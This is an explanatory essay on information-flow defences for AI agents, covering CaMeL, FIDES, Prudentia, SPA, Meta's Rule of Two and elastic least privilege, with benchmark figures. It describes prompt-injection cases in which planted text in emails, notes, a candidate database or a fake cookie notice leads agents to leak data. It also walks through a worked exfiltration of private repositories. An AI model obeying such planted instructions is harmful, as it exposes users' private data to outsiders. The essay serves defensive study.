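The computer scientist Butler Lampson described this aim in 1973 and named it the *confinement problem*. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote, and wants to be sure that it passes the data to nobody but her. Even if the system blocks messages and saved files, the program could hide a few digits of her salary in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can time. Lampson called the slowdown a *covert channel*, a route that isn't meant to carry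 information at all.

An agent can reveal information in many ways, because anything it does after reading can depend on what it read. If it books a train to Leeds only when the mailbox mentions a merger, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the mailbox's contents.

### One email in a labelled system

Information-flow control deals with the ordinary routes by which information passes. It attaches a label to each piece of data and to anything made from that data, as ADEPT did with military classifications. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976.

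Systems for agents usually have two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted, or as untrusted if an outsider could have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both reader lists may see the result, and the result is untrusted if either piece is.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers email for a user, Alex. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet.

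| Step | What happens | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read and label | The agent opens Priya's email | Alex, Priya |
| Read and label | The agent opens Marco's email | Alex, Marco |
| Combine | The agent drafts a reply to Marco | Alex |
| Attempt to send | A program outside the model compares Marco with the draft's label | Alex |
| Refuse | The program blocks the email, or asks Alex to decide | Alex |

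If Priya had copied Marco into her email, his name would have been on both lists and the reply would have gone out. The check doesn't depend on the draft's content, so it would also stop a reply containing only "I'll get back to you", because the agent wrote it after reading Priya's email.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Labels alone don't stop a model from reading a planted instruction and trying to follow it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

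1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarises whatever the program needs.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

Suppose the user wants to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes could spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a second recipient, because the first model finished writing the program before anything opened the notes.

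CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that the protection therefore depends on somebody writing correct and complete rules for every tool.

The method also rules out some useful work. If a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

### FIDES and the tasks it loses

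Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It also hides untrusted text from the main model, but the model can open it. If it does, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted and blocks some later actions.

The main model can instead send a second model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether any email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for a planted instruction. It protects secrets less well, because a single answer can reveal a whole secret, such as whether the Cardiff office is closing. Seventeen yes-or-no answers can reveal a salary of up to $131,071 to the nearest dollar.

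Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without restricted answers, on the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Progent. With the model GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its checks switched on. With the checks off, 21 succeeded. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but at a high cost in completed tasks:

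| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the lost banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. Other losses occurred because the model handled hidden text clumsily. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

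The perfect security score depends on every field being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a firm doesn't know in advance where an attacker will plant text.

### Later versions

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reported that CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argued that this comparison was unfair because real agents without such defences stop to ask for approval, so they counted the tasks an agent could finish without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without asking, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for their new system, Prudentia.

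Prudentia gives the model the rules so that it can plan with them in mind. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a task that an attacker has added to the email, the agent can do that too without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would stop harmful actions, but few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment did so.

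Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, keeps the labels on information that an agent stores for later. This would have helped in the Cardiff example, because the planning guide would have carried the closure plan's reader list, which didn't include the salesman. The label would also have to change whenever the plan's access list changed, or the sales manager would stay on the label after losing access to the plan.

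SPA writes one complete plan for each request and abandons the request if the plan breaks a rule. On AgentDojo, the checks reduced successful attacks to zero but cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the refused plans used outside information to decide an important action, as much legitimate work does.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never followed the instruction, but copied a summary containing it into a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

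The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was smaller with stronger models.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear. The agent in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) needed plans with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. It kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to trick it into following a branch that was already in the plan.

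### Labels that spread too far

The list of people allowed to see an agent's report shrinks quickly as the agent reads more documents. Suppose a colleague is allowed to read 90% of a firm's documents, and an agent writes a report after reading some at random. She can see the report only if she is allowed to read every document the agent read. The chance of that is 0.9ⁿ for n documents, which is 35% for ten documents, 12% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. After searching a whole mailbox, the agent could probably show its findings only to the mailbox's owner.

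*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and suggests recording how much information each output carries about each source, instead of only whether it carries any. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an action and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods it was compared with, and it let no attack through. But dropping a label by mistake removes the protection, and a model's output doesn't reliably show which documents influenced it.

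*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that existing methods for tracking labels slow agents down substantially, and that the field still needs principled rules for when to relax a label.

### The Agents Rule of Two

A simpler approach ignores individual documents and limits what an agent may combine in one session. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent working by itself should have at most two of these properties:

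- It processes text that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule extends the lethal trifecta because the rule's last property also covers actions such as deleting files. An agent searching for the disputed invoice has the first two properties, since outsiders can send messages to the mailbox and its contents are private. Under the rule, the user must therefore send any messages instead of the agent.

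Meta allows three exceptions. An agent may have all three properties if a person or some other reliable check approves its actions. It may start a new session with an empty context. It may also make a one-way switch, for example by browsing the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Planted text from the web may still be in its context, but the agent cannot send the files out.

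The rule is easy to apply because a developer has to answer only three questions about an agent. It is also crude, since a mailbox with one private message counts the same as a complete set of medical records. Meta presents it as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that it doesn't protect against excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege*, which applies the Rule of Two through a budget. An agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow more, within limits set by its owner. Each minute it holds a borrowed permission uses up some of the budget, and the amount depends on how powerful the permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination.

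As with the Chinese Wall rule, past access matters. A session that has had access to private data still counts as having that access until the firm discards the context.

For each forbidden combination, the system works out what share of its properties the session already has. If φ is the largest of these shares, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). For the Rule of Two, this gives:

| Properties in the session | φ | Multiplier |
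|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 |
| Three | 1 | Refused at any price |

In the paper's example, permission to read a repository has a basic price of 1 unit a minute, and permission to write to one has a basic price of 3. A coding agent that has read public bug reports already has one property, which sets its multiplier at 1.5, so reading a public repository's code costs it 1.5 units a minute. Writing to that repository would add a second property and raise the multiplier to 3 for everything the agent has borrowed, so reading and writing together would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent can see these prices in advance, which gives it a reason to ask for write access only once it has found the bug.

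Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack like the one on GitHub. The user has 48 private repositories. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. While summarising public bug reports, the agent reads a planted instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92–99 | The agent gets access to eight private repositories, one a minute. Repeated requests raise the price, so the total cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. |
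| 96 | It tries to publish. This would add the third property, so the system refuses. |
| 100 | It can't afford a ninth repository. The system starts combining its further requests into one, and the owner sees an agent asking for 22 more private repositories during a simple summary. |
| 110 | The budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. |
| 125 | It tries to publish again. The system refuses, because the session has still had access to private data. |

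This is an illustration. The researchers chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works and did not test it on a real agent.

The ban on the third property stopped the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could reach. That limit is weaker than it looks, because the budget is used up by the minute and the agent can read a file in seconds. Under the paper's own formulas and settings, an agent that gave up access to each repository after one minute could access about 40 of the 48 before the budget stopped it. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, and they recommend banning access if its misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval for each use.

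### Risk tokens and access budgets

Researchers first proposed charging for access as a way to manage people. Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. The report proposed measuring risk in tokens, with one token standing for the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens, so people would have a reason to choose safer access.

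| Scheme | What people pay for | What happens when they run out |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, 2004 | Each access, according to its risk | They ask a manager for more |
| Risk markets, 2007–08 | Access riskier than a set level | They buy more tokens |
| Budget-based access control, 2010 | Exceptional access | They face a penalty |
| Budget-aware roles, 2012–13 | Each use of a permission, and any extra access | The system flags them for an audit |

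These schemes required people to make extra decisions all day. The designers of the budget-aware roles also worried that people would spend whatever was left in their budgets at the end of each period to avoid losing it. An agent can compare prices before every action without getting tired, and its budget can refill continuously.

But the schemes relied on people wanting to save their budgets, because spending too fast could lead to an audit. The prospect of an audit doesn't deter an agent, and an agent following a planted instruction may spend its whole budget. The system therefore has to withdraw the agent's access when the budget runs out. An attacker could still use up the budget to stop the agent from working, or use the prices to learn which files are sensitive.

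### When information has to get out

A user may want to release private information, as when a developer decides to publish some of her private code. Elastic least privilege would stop an agent from publishing it if the agent had also read public bug reports, and a new session wouldn't help if the agent had to read the same material again. Somebody has to approve the exception, or a trusted process has to produce a cleaned copy for a separate session. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users lower a document's confidentiality, just as they can vouch for its integrity. They decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation, and chose to ask for approval of each action instead.

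A sample rule Microsoft published for posting messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, permits a message if every member of the channel is allowed to read the contents, or if the agent has read only trusted material. The second condition deliberately lets users share what they like while preventing an outsider from triggering a leak. But an agent that has read only trusted internal files could still post everyone's salary to the whole team by mistake. The Rule of Two would also allow this, because such an agent has only two of the three properties.

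### Wrong labels and permitted answers

All these systems depend on somebody labelling data and tools correctly. A tool wrongly labelled as unable to send anything out would let an agent complete a forbidden combination. Microsoft worked with GitHub on labels that mark everything in a private repository as trusted. That is usually reasonable, but a developer might paste in a customer's bug report that contains a planted instruction.

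Missing labels can be just as harmful. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of its software for building agents. FIDES treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). If a developer forgets to label the payroll tool, the checks will treat salaries as public. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults would require the opposite, and Microsoft asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default.

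Even correct labels can fail to restrict what an agent infers, because the label on a conclusion is only as strict as the labels on its sources combined. An executive assistant who is allowed to read the travel calendar, the legal invoices and the data room's user list is also allowed to read the agent's conclusion from them that a merger is likely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on aggregation as one of the two main gaps that remain in controlling agents.

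Costa and colleagues also treat answers to the user as harmless by default, so FIDES checks what an agent sends to other people but not what it tells the user. A firm could check those answers too, but no access list records whether the user should know about, for example, a merger.
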